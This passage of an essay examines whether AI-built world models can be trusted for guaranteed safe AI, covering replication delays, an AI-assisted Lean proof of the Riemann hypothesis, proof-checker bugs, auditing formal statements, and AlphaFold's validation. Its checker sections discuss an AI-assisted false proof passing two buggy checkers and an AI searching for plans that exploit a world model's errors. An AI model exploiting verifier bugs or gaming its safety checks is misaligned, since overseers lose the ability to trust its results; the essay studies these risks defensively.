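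The replication crisis leaves the case for relying on well-tested theories largely intact, because science does not depend much on single papers. Engineers trust Newton's laws for bridges because many people have used and tested them for centuries, whereas a new psychology result may have only one study behind it. The crisis does weaken the case for having an AI assemble a world model from the literature, as in Dalrymple's suggestion to extract equations from scientific papers. If part of a medical model relied on 20 findings, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be about 12% ($0.9^{20}$).

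Somebody would have to separate the sound findings from the weak ones, and people can do this to some extent. In SCORE, two groups of human forecasters correctly predicted 76% and 78% of replication outcomes. None of three automated systems predicted the outcomes consistently, but these systems came from a programme that began in 2019, so they are weak evidence about current AI.

Scientists have long known that correction can be slow. According to *The Shifting ‘Self’ of Science’s Self-Governing Capacity*, *Nature* held in 1983 that fraud "will probably be exposed by the scientific process in the long run", but admitted that this was not true in the short run. Garisto mentions a landmark 2006 paper in *Nature* on Alzheimer's disease that drew no public allegations of doctored images until 2022. The journal retracted it in 2024.

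| Error | When it arose | When researchers exposed or measured it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPERA's timing fault | 2011 | 2012 | 5 months after the announcement |
| Schön's data | 1998–2001 | 2002 | 1 to 4 years |
| Unreliable psychology findings | 2008 | 2015 | 7 years |
| Images in the Alzheimer's paper | 2006 | 2022 | 16 years |
| Unreliable findings in SCORE | 2009–2018 | 2026 | 8 to 17 years |

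Somebody eventually caught the error in each of these cases, so they leave out any errors that nobody has caught yet. OPERA's fault was found fastest, and its own team was looking for a mistake.

A developer about to release an AI system cannot wait seven years to find out whether its world model is right. If the same share of the remaining serious errors were found each year, and half were found within four years, 84% would still be there after the first year of use. A delay in correcting a wrong theory about memory or attitudes mostly wastes research time, but an AI that prescribes drugs could harm patients until its errors are found.

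Much of the delay came from a lack of incentives, though, and money could shorten it. The Brazilian project cost about $208,000, or roughly $2,300 for each valid replication. A regulator could require that the findings a safety guarantee depends on most be independently replicated before anyone uses the system.

Finding people to do the work may be harder than paying for it. In *The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative*, Amaral, Neves and colleagues originally promised results in 2021, but the first ones appeared in 2025, after the pandemic and supplier problems delayed many experiments. The organisers told eLife that most academic laboratories are not used to testing a claim under rules fixed in advance, and that nobody can create this expertise from scratch when the need arises. The laboratories that would check an AI's model of medicine would therefore need funding and practice well before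 the model existed.

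## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof written by AI and checked by computer

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The proof was too long to read, but mathematicians had spent years building tools to check proofs by computer, and by the next day other people had confirmed that it was correct without reading it in full. This is the clearest case so far of people having good reason to accept an AI-made result that they could not follow.

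Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers $s$ greater than 1 is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that at all its other zeros the real part of $s$ is ½. If he was right, the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value only within a tight limit.

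Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. Alpöge's announcement was unusual because he published no paper, only a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Reading the code at one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would take almost 3,000 days.

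Borretti (2026), in *Re*, quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge wanted to combine two very different ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and he found the right situation to try them in. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

### How a proof checker works

A proof checker tests whether each step of a proof follows from axioms, definitions or earlier steps by a fixed rule of logic. Under one such rule, B follows from "if A, then B" and "A". Given "if a number is divisible by 4, it is even" and "12 is divisible by 4", the checker accepts "12 is even". It rejects any step that no rule allows, however plausible. Checking a step doesn't require knowing where the proof is heading, so a fairly small program can check a proof of any length. Lean's users call this program the kernel. Other parts of Lean help people and AI systems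 write proofs, which the kernel then checks.

Hardwig's layperson had to know that the expert was honest and competent. But Lean's kernel applies the same rules whoever the author is, so it matters little that an AI wrote most of this proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious and recommends testing them as strictly as code written to deceive. People have to trust the checker, the axioms and the formal statement of the theorem instead of the author.

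Alpöge's code proves five theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation to related functions. All five depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick an object from any non-empty collection. The third lets a proof merge objects that are equivalent for some purpose, as a clock face merges 3:00 and 15:00. Ordinary mathematics relies on all three. A single command lists the axioms behind a theorem and would also reveal any gap filled with Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

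### Checking 17 million lines in a day

Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which certified the proof on 21 November, answered all four. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of checked mathematics.)

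| Question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | The code proves the statement already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted. |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same raw proof file. |
| Does it prove that statement and not another? | Two independent programs compared the theorem with a separate copy of the statement, and they matched. |
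| Could a bug have let a false proof through? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the raw proof. |

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that nanoda, a second checker, found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions, theorems and other items on which the results depend. Sutherland, at MIT, offers the raw proof for download in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It is about 62 gigabytes unpacked. One checker took less than four minutes to check it on a large computer, so sceptics can repeat the test far more easily than a biology experiment.

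Both men ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so the company's AI helped test its own proof. This would be a serious weakness if nobody else had checked, but dozens of other people had compiled the code, and both men published their logs.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It proves exactly the same five statements. Rubinstein checked it with the six kernels that come with Lean, and all of them had accepted it after five hours.

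### When a checker is wrong

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, but it was wrong. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, explains that the kernel had omitted a check on one complicated kind of definition. A week-old copy of nanoda made that check but omitted a different one, so both programs accepted the proof. The developers had already fixed nanoda, and they fixed the kernel within an hour of the bug report.

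Two rare bugs would hardly ever affect the same honest proof. But if someone searches for a proof that exploits both, the second checker will miss the same error as the first, so having separate teams write the checkers no longer makes the checks independent. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival system Isabelle, doubts that second checkers are worthwhile. He wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a kernel. Two days later de Moura reported several. A researcher at OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda had caught them all. Because these came from a deliberate search for bugs, they don't show how often, in ordinary use,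 a second checker would catch a false proof that the kernel missed.

Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with proofs of their own reliability. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes con-leche, which is proved to accept no false theorem if ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. Con-leche helped certify the Riemann proof in November, so Claude had written most of that proof and also one of the programs that checked it. Two other checks reduce this circularity, because Lean's official kernel had checked con-leche's reliability proof, and nanoda, written by another programmer, separately accepted the Riemann proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, adds that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked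 to.

### Whether the statement means what people think

No checker can tell whether a formal statement says what its readers believe it says. Buzzard's example looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n \quad \text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c \text{ and } n \geq 3$$

In Lean, however, 0 is a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. This mistake makes the statement false, so nobody could prove it, and someone might notice the mistake when their attempts fail. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If an engineer wrote "every valve rated above 10 bar and below 5 bar is safe", a checker would accept a proof at once, because no such valve exists.

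For the Riemann hypothesis, people had to examine very little. Mathlib's statement amounts to one line:

$$\text{if } \zeta(s) = 0,\ s \neq 1 \text{ and } s \text{ is not } -2, -4, -6, \dots, \text{ then } \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The condition $s \neq 1$ is there because the zeta function has no value at 1. Lean requires one, so Mathlib assigns it by convention. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formal statement before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to make the proof easier. In the same project, Loeffler and Stoll proved a classic theorem of Dirichlet's about prime numbers, which would have been difficult if their definitions had been badly wrong.

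Other statements take far more reading. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. The theorem's formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard wrote on Xena that he had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom's system had proved it. Buzzard looked at 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code in October. For about 38 of them, the code did not include a statement of the accompanying paper's main theorem, although OpenAI had never said that it did.

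A written proof can also differ from the Lean proof published with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, found such a mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, so the Lean check was no evidence for the written argument. They also argue that no algorithm can resolve all the ambiguities in mathematical prose. Alpöge published no written proof, so he avoided the problem. A safety specification is harder to protect because it will often begin as a sentence in a law or a company policy. Somebody has to translate that sentence into formal language, and a proof checker cannot confirm that the translation is correct.

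### Fifty years of unreadable proofs

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They used a computer to check well over a thousand cases, and some mathematicians objected to a proof that no person could check by hand. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of Johannes Kepler's conjecture of 1611, which holds that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than grocers stack oranges. His proof also relied on large computer calculations. After several years, the referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the calculations.

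Formal proofs settled both cases. Georges Gonthier completed one for the four colour theorem in 2005, and Hales's team finished theirs in 2014. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that his team's proof took about 20 work-years. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

The best-known argument against relying on such proofs is from 1979. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, explain it to one another, simplify it, use it in their own work and find mistakes as they do so, not simply because a proof exists. They concluded that formal proofs of a computer program's correctness could never earn the same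 confidence, because these proofs are so long and dull that nobody would put them through this process.

Machine checking has largely removed the worry about mistakes in reasoning. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same generalised hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after it went online, Vakil added that several readers had found problems with the help of AI models. Computer checking took only hours for the proof Alpöge announced, which was many times longer. The comparison is a little unfair, since *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Masullo himself calls his draft far from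 ready.

Part of the social process now takes place around the tools. More than 700 people have contributed to Mathlib, according to Hales, and rival programmers look for bugs in the kernel. Their work supports every proof that uses these tools, including proofs that nobody reads.

Checkers do not help people explain a proof or build on it. The number theorist Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, tells students to aim for understanding rather than being first to prove something "by button pressing". Mathematicians have begun trying to understand Alpöge's proof. An online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and traces the main difficulty to one estimate about prime numbers. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with three AI systems, but it assumes 13 steps without proof. On 1 December, hundreds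 of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for a talk on the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

Understanding a safety guarantee would also be useful, because people who know why it holds are more likely to notice when one of its assumptions stops being true.

### A valid proof about a bottle of water

The Riemann hypothesis is about numbers, so its proof needs no assumptions about the physical world. A safety proof does. Suppose a factory seals 1,000 millilitres of water at 20°C in a steel bottle that can hold 1,050, and an AI has to prove that cold weather will never burst it. Let $V(T)$ be the volume of the water, in millilitres, at temperature $T$. The world model contains three assumptions:

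1. At 20°C the volume is 1,000 millilitres, so $V(20) = 1000$.
2. Cooling never makes the water expand, so if $S \leq T$, then $V(S) \leq V(T)$.
3. The bottle bursts only if the volume exceeds 1,050 millilitres.

For any temperature $T$ of 20°C or less, it follows that

$$V(T) \leq V(20) = 1000 < 1050$$

so the bottle does not burst. Every step is valid, and all six of Lean's kernels would accept the proof. But water expands by about 9% when it freezes, to roughly 1,090 millilitres, and the bottle can burst. The second assumption is true of most liquids, and of water above 4°C, so years of tests in a mild climate would have confirmed it. The command that lists axioms would not expose it either, because the assumption is part of the theorem itself, which says only that *if* the three assumptions hold, the bottle is safe.

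Assumptions that contradict each other are even worse. Suppose another engineer adds the true volume of the ice, $V(-5) = 1090$, to the model and keeps the other assumptions. The first two assumptions imply that the volume at −5°C cannot exceed 1,000. In standard logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so the checker would accept a proof that the bottle never bursts and also a proof that it always does. An AI that had to find a safety proof might find the contradiction before any auditor did. Developers can guard against this by describing a possible situation in which all the assumptions hold at once. The original three would pass that test, because some other liquid could behave as they describe.

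In guaranteed safe AI, the world model and the safety specification are part of the statement that the verifier proves, so people have to audit that statement. For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement was one line, with definitions that experts had already vetted. For a national power grid, it would include every assumption about transformers, weather and demand that the proof relies on. A checker can shorten the audit by identifying assumptions that the proof never uses. The assumption about water would stay on the list, and somebody would have to know about ice or freeze a bottle of water to discover that it is false.

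## AlphaFold: trusting an opaque AI because its predictions succeed

Someone who could not follow the proof could still expose the false assumption by freezing one bottle of water. Tests of this kind led biologists to accept AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. They cannot trace how it arrives at a shape, but they can compare its prediction with a shape measured in a laboratory. Philosophers disagree about whether a record of successful predictions is enough to justify trusting the system, or whether somebody must also understand it and take responsibility for it.

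A protein is a chain of small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does and where a drug could attach to it. Measuring the shape of a single protein with X-rays or an electron microscope can take years. By 2020 the main public archive, the Protein Data Bank, held about 170,000 structures, according to Zakharova, in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*. Biologists already knew the amino-acid sequences of many millions of proteins.

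AlphaFold 2, the version that made the breakthrough, learned from the measured structures. Given a new sequence, it first looks for similar sequences in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, since a change at one calls for a matching change at the other. A neural network combines many such clues to calculate where the atoms should be. Its developers know how they built and trained the network, but nobody can say which rules of folding, if any, it has learned.

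### A contest with hidden answers

The evidence that convinced biologists came from CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded this contest in 1994, as The Decoder's *CASP15* recounts, and it takes place every two years. Laboratories that have just measured a protein's structure, or are about to, send the organisers its sequence before publishing the structure. Contestants submit predictions by a deadline. Independent assessors, who see a number instead of each group's name, then compare the predictions with the measurements.

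CASP's contestants cannot adjust a prediction to fit the protein's structure, because nobody has published that structure yet. Physicists who analyse their data blind have to hide the result from themselves.

To score a prediction, the assessors lay it over the measured structure and count how many amino acids are close to the right place. If $P_d$ is the percentage within $d$ ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom), the main score is

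$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

A prediction scores 91 if 80% of its amino acids are within 1 ångström of their measured positions, 90% within 2, 95% within 4 and 99% within 8. Researchers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result, because two measurements of the same protein also differ slightly.

In a 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 overall and 87 on the hardest group of proteins. The Decoder reports that it matched experimental accuracy for 70 of the nearly 100 proteins. The assessors knew it only as group 427, but its entries were so much better than the rest that most people guessed whose they were.

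Some laboratories had also sent in proteins whose structures they could not work out from their own data. The organisers gave them AlphaFold 2's predictions for seven of these, and the laboratories then solved four. This further tested the predictions, because a badly wrong one would not have fitted experimental data that AlphaFold had never seen.

According to CASP, predictions of how several proteins bind together in a complex became far more accurate in 2022, but the 2024 results suggested that progress had levelled off in some key areas. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues found in *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* that the 2024 contestants had not missed the overall fold of any single-protein target. They still had trouble with truncated sequences, irregular stretches and proteins that change shape when they bind to another chain.

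Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories of the latest round, CASP17, including single proteins and complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs and picks the best candidate. The rankings only compare teams with one another, so they do not show whether the plateau has ended. If the programs all learned from the Protein Data Bank, they may share mistakes, leaving no correct candidate to pick.

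CASP's funding is less independent than its scoring. According to a STAT report that boboviz (2025) quoted on a forum, Google DeepMind, the best-known contestant, would make a one-time gift to support the contest for about a year. A sponsor could influence which tasks the contest sets, though it cannot change the measured structures used for scoring.

### Confidence scores and their failures

Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now contains more than 260 million predictions, roughly a thousand for every measured structure. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes a newer atlas that is much larger. Zakharova points out that most users do not test a predicted structure before they build on it. Drug researchers, for example, may use a predicted structure to design molecules and only test those molecules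 in the laboratory much later.

Users therefore need to know which predictions to believe. AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. A score above 90 means the predicted position is probably very accurate. A score below 50 often means that part of the protein has no fixed shape. The network learned to produce these scores by estimating how well its structures would match the measured ones. Anyone can check the scores against new measurements, just as people can check whether it rains on 70% of the days for which a forecaster gave a 70% chance. When DeepMind did this for 10,795 protein chains, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.76.

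Even predictions with high confidence scores can be wrong. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions directly with X-ray data and found very substantial errors in about 10% of those with the highest confidence. Specialists seem wary. Only 6% of the structural biologists in a survey by Hill and Stein said they usually or always trust AlphaFold's results, according to the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a blog critical of AI.

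Some proteins switch between two quite different shapes, and AlphaFold often finds only one. Lauren Porter's team tested it on such proteins, using every version of AlphaFold 2 as well as AlphaFold 3, and counted a success only if it produced both shapes, Chemistry World reports. Across more than 280,000 predicted structures, it succeeded for 35% of the proteins that were probably in its training data and for one of the seven that were not. AlphaFold 2's confidence scores also tended to count against the correct alternative shapes, so they failed to flag errors on the same proteins where the predictions failed. This is a common-cause error, because the same network produces both the predictions and the scores.

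AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to drugs and other molecules. In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested whether it and three similar models respect the physics of binding. They chose an enzyme that holds a small molecule, ATP, in a pocket. In the sequence they gave the models, they replaced the amino acids around the pocket with the smallest kind. This removed most of what holds ATP in place, but all four models put it there anyway. When the researchers filled the pocket with bulky amino acids instead, the models still tended to put ATP in or near it, sometimes with atoms overlapping. The models had probably learned where ATP usually sits in such enzymes but not what keeps it there. In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, couteiral concludes that people cannot trust AlphaFold 3's predictions the way they can trust AlphaFold 2's.

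Many philosophers hold that the success of a theory's predictions would be a miracle if the theory were not at least roughly true. *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* (Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel, 2024) extends this argument to AlphaFold 2 and concludes that it probably represents critical aspects of proteins accurately. James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found some evidence for this view in 2022. They showed that AlphaFold 2 could tell good candidate structures from bad ones without any related sequences, so it seems to have learned something about which shapes are stable. But a network can represent natural proteins well and still go wrong on altered ones, just as Newton's theory could account for the orbit of Uranus but not that of Mercury.

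### Whether somebody has to understand the system

Koskinen argues that AI of this kind breaks the chain of trust on which science depends. Her argument has six steps:

1. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they lack the expertise to check.
2. This is acceptable only if they can trust those colleagues, which requires people who can answer for what they did.
3. A scientist may use an instrument that she does not understand, as long as someone she can trust understands it and takes responsibility for it.
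4. Some AI systems are so fast and complex that no human being could understand them fully, including their developers.
5. The AI cannot take responsibility for itself.
6. Scientists who rely on such systems therefore depend on something for which nobody can take informed responsibility.

The fourth step uses a distinction from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A microscope is opaque to a biologist who has never studied optics, but she could learn. A process is *essentially* opaque to people if human limits prevent them from ever knowing everything relevant about it.

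Koskinen describes a small printed patch of swirling colours that makes image-recognition systems classify almost any scene as a toaster. A scientist would notice if a system classified a seagull as a toaster, but might miss an equally serious error that was less absurd.

She claims that philosophers have no satisfactory account of why using opaque AI is acceptable, but she doesn't conclude that scientists should stop using it. She sees no problem if an AI only suggests an idea that people then justify by other means. This exception covers predicted structures that a laboratory later measures, but not the millions that nobody measures.

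Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, argues that developers can take responsibility for a system they do not fully understand if they design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably. Parents are usually liable for damage done by their three-year-old, even though they do not understand everything that goes on in the child's brain. Scientists do not fully understand their own minds either, so Koskinen's standard of full understanding would rule out trusting any scientist. Peters adds that this standard would let AI companies deny responsibility for a product by pointing out that nobody understands it.

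The comparison with parents is limited, because a parent's liability for a broken window gives nobody a reason to believe what the child says. Koskinen drew a similar distinction in her May 2024 reply, writing that developers are morally, and in some cases legally, responsible for a tool even though they cannot take *informed* responsibility for its results. This removes the excuse that worried Peters, but it doesn't explain how anyone can vouch for the results.

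She answered the point about human minds by saying that scientists publish reasons others can evaluate, rather than asking colleagues to accept a claim because of what went on in someone's head. Someone who classifies a particular case must be able to explain on request how they did it, and nobody can do this for an opaque AI. Software that explains an AI's decisions afterwards may give a plausible account that differs from what the AI did.

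Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, responds with the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. The neuroradiologist cannot list everything that influenced her judgement, but she can point to the deposits she saw, describe her training and cite her record of correct diagnoses. Explanation software can highlight the part of a scan that most influenced an AI's output, and developers can then hide that part and see whether the AI's performance drops. No single method is foolproof, so Peters recommends combining several and suggests that trust should come in degrees.

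Peters is right that demanding complete understanding would exclude human experts too. But scientists have had centuries to learn how people go wrong, and they have developed blind analysis, control groups and peer review in response. The patch that looks like a toaster shows that an AI can fail in ways no person would, and existing safeguards may not catch such failures.

### Trusting the people who ran the tests

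Explanations played little part in AlphaFold's acceptance. Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, uses AlphaFold as a counterexample to Koskinen. On this view, users of an opaque system need compelling evidence from tests that it is reliable for the purpose at hand, and trustworthy researchers who have carried out those tests properly. They don't also need to trust someone who understands the system.

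This describes what happened at CASP well, and it undermines the third step of Koskinen's argument. Users of an instrument need someone who can vouch for its accuracy, but understanding how it works is only one basis for doing so. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain.

Durán defends a similar position called computational reliabilism, in which an algorithm's output is justified if there are good indicators that the algorithm is reliable, such as formal checks, performance measures and expert judgement. Koskinen had objected to an earlier version that it describes scientific practice well but leaves out accountability. Ortmann's second condition goes some way to meeting the objection, because the people who run the tests can be held to account. In AlphaFold's case, most of the responsibility has an owner:

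| Part of the process | Who can answer for it |
|---|---|
| The measured structures | The laboratories that measured them |
| The network's design, training and stated limits | Google DeepMind |
| The scores in the contest | CASP's assessors |
| The decision to use a particular prediction | The scientist who uses it |
| Why the network predicted this shape for this protein | Nobody |

John Jumper, who led the development of AlphaFold, discussed the same question at a meeting of Nobel laureates in 2026. The main conclusion of *AI Is Changing Science* (Mihai, 2026) is that trust still comes from old-fashioned testing.

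The last row of the table still matters because people who understand how a system works can tell where its good record stops applying. An engineer who knows how a mercury thermometer works can say, without testing it, that it will fail below −39°C, where mercury freezes. Nobody could work out which proteins AlphaFold would get wrong in the same way. Porter's team had to find the problem with shape-switching proteins by testing them, and there may be other kinds of failure that nobody has thought to test for. Koskinen's worry therefore still applies in a narrower form. Tests can justify relying on an opaque system in conditions like those of the tests, but when conditions change, nobody may know that the tests no longer justify relying on it.

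### Knowledge that belongs to the community

Hardwig left open whether an individual or only the community knows a result that no one person can check. Zakharova argues that AlphaFold makes the second answer more attractive. She starts with three claims that seem plausible separately but conflict in this case:

1. AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge.
2. A prediction that nobody has confirmed is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a known theory, law or mechanism.
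3. Scientific knowledge cannot be completely inaccessible to every human being.

She solves this by giving up the third. She draws on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that science as a whole can know something that no individual scientist knows. For this to happen, Bird says, the scientific community must produce claims that can be true or false, have ways of filtering out the false ones, and use the results in further work. Zakharova thinks that if AlphaFold has picked up a general principle of folding, science can know this principle even though no scientist does.

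She assumes for the sake of argument that AlphaFold has found such a principle, but the evidence from altered and shape-switching proteins puts this in some doubt. Giving up the second claim would be simpler. The contest gives biologists good grounds to accept many of the predictions, whether or not a hidden principle is behind them.

Zakharova defends the second claim by comparing an unconfirmed prediction to a lottery ticket. Someone who knows the odds still does not know that their ticket will lose. This may be a good reason not to call such a prediction knowledge, but it matters less for a safety guarantee, which only has to give the correct odds.

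The community view still requires checks, since Bird's second condition calls for a filter that works. Song (2026) also attributes AlphaFold's reliability to its connections with other scientific work and scientific communities. These include connections with the laboratories that keep measuring structures. If the laboratories stopped, the community would go on using the predictions but would gradually lose its means of finding out which were wrong. There is little sign of this so far, and the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project reports that researchers have published more experimental structures since AlphaFold 2 than before.

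### From proteins to a world model

The developers of a world model could copy CASP's method. For a model of a power grid, an independent body could withhold new substation measurements, ask the AI to predict them and state its confidence, and publish the scores. Each round would need new measurements, because the AI might have learned from the old ones. Such a contest could show that a model handles ordinary conditions well, and the public could hold the independent body responsible for the testing.

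It would be much harder to copy the low cost of AlphaFold's errors. Crooked Timber (2026), an academic blog, treats opacity as a practical trade-off between the benefit of an output and the cost of inspecting the process behind it. A rough version of this trade-off compares the cost $C$ of checking a prediction with the loss $L$ if it is wrong. If $p$ is the chance that it is wrong, and a check would always reveal the error, then relying on the prediction unchecked makes sense only when

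$$p \times L < C$$

Suppose measuring a protein costs $100,000, and a wrong prediction would waste $20,000 of laboratory work. With a 10% chance of error, the expected loss is $2,000, so skipping the measurement makes sense. If the same error could cause $1 billion of damage, skipping the measurement would make sense only if the chance of error were below 1 in 10,000. Supporting that figure would take about 30,000 tests without a failure, by the rule of three. CASP, which tests roughly 100 proteins every two years, would need about 600 years to run that many.

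Errors in medicine already do more harm than errors in protein research. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* argues that opaque AI can undermine doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high, even though it is often very accurate. A biologist who uses a wrong structure usually finds out when an experiment fails, but a hospital might find out that a world model was wrong only after patients were harmed.

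A world model would also be used differently from AlphaFold, whose predictions scientists can check against measured structures. In guaranteed safe AI, the verifier uses the world model to check whether another AI's plan is safe. If AI also wrote the world model, that would be like letting a CASP contestant supply the structures used to score its own entry. An error in the model could lead the verifier to approve a dangerous plan, and no low score would reveal the mistake.

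Searching for plans that pass would make this worse. In 2022 researchers at the University of Washington ran AlphaFold 2 in reverse to find new sequences that it confidently predicted would fold into particular shapes. They made 150 of these proteins, and most did not dissolve, a common sign that a protein has not folded properly. AlphaFold's good record came from natural proteins, but the search had favoured sequences on which AlphaFold was overconfident. A second network, ProteinMPNN, then designed new sequences for such shapes, and most of those proteins did dissolve. An AI that looked for the cheapest plan its world model rated as safe could exploit the model's errors in the same way, even if it did not intend to deceive anyone. A separately built model might catch some of these plans if it did not share the errors.

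Advocates could avoid part of the problem by asking AI for theories instead of predictions. In *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences*, Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024) call AlphaFold 2 an oracle because it predicts accurately without explaining how proteins fold. They want AI to produce mathematical theories that people can read and test. The AI could then remain opaque, just as physicists can test Einstein's equations without knowing what happened in his brain. World models at level 3 in the ranking by Dalrymple and colleagues would have to be readable in this way, and experts could look for the conditions under which the theory should fail. AlphaFold is not a precedent for that kind of audit, because it has not produced a theory of folding for biologists to examine.

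## AI researchers: when AI builds the theories

AlphaFold makes one kind of prediction, and people decide how to use it. Newer AI systems propose hypotheses, write and run the code to test them, and report the results as papers. An AI-built world model would probably come from systems like these. How far people could rely on it would depend on how much of the systems' work holds up when checked, and on who checks it.

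### An AI-written paper that passed peer review

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built a system called the AI Scientist to do research on machine learning, where experiments run entirely on computers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Given a broad topic, the system lists research ideas, searches the literature and drops ideas that are too close to existing work. It then writes code for the experiments, fixes the code when it crashes, and develops the most promising versions further. Finally, it writes a paper from its own notes and graphs.

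The team sent three of these papers to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that an AI had written some of the 43 papers, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, and would very probably have been accepted if the team had not withdrawn it, as planned. The other two did not meet the bar for acceptance. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so about two out of three papers of ordinary quality would have been accepted.

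The reviewers also saw the system at its best, because team members had picked the most promising output at each stage and checked that the code ran and did what the paper described. This selection mattered because the team lists faulty code and inaccurate citations among the system's common failures. The team itself thought that one paper was good enough for the workshop and none for the main conference. The system used AI models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models would probably write better papers. Yamada and colleagues found that quality rose with each generation of models, although they measured it with an AI reviewer.

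### Kosmos: four statements in five

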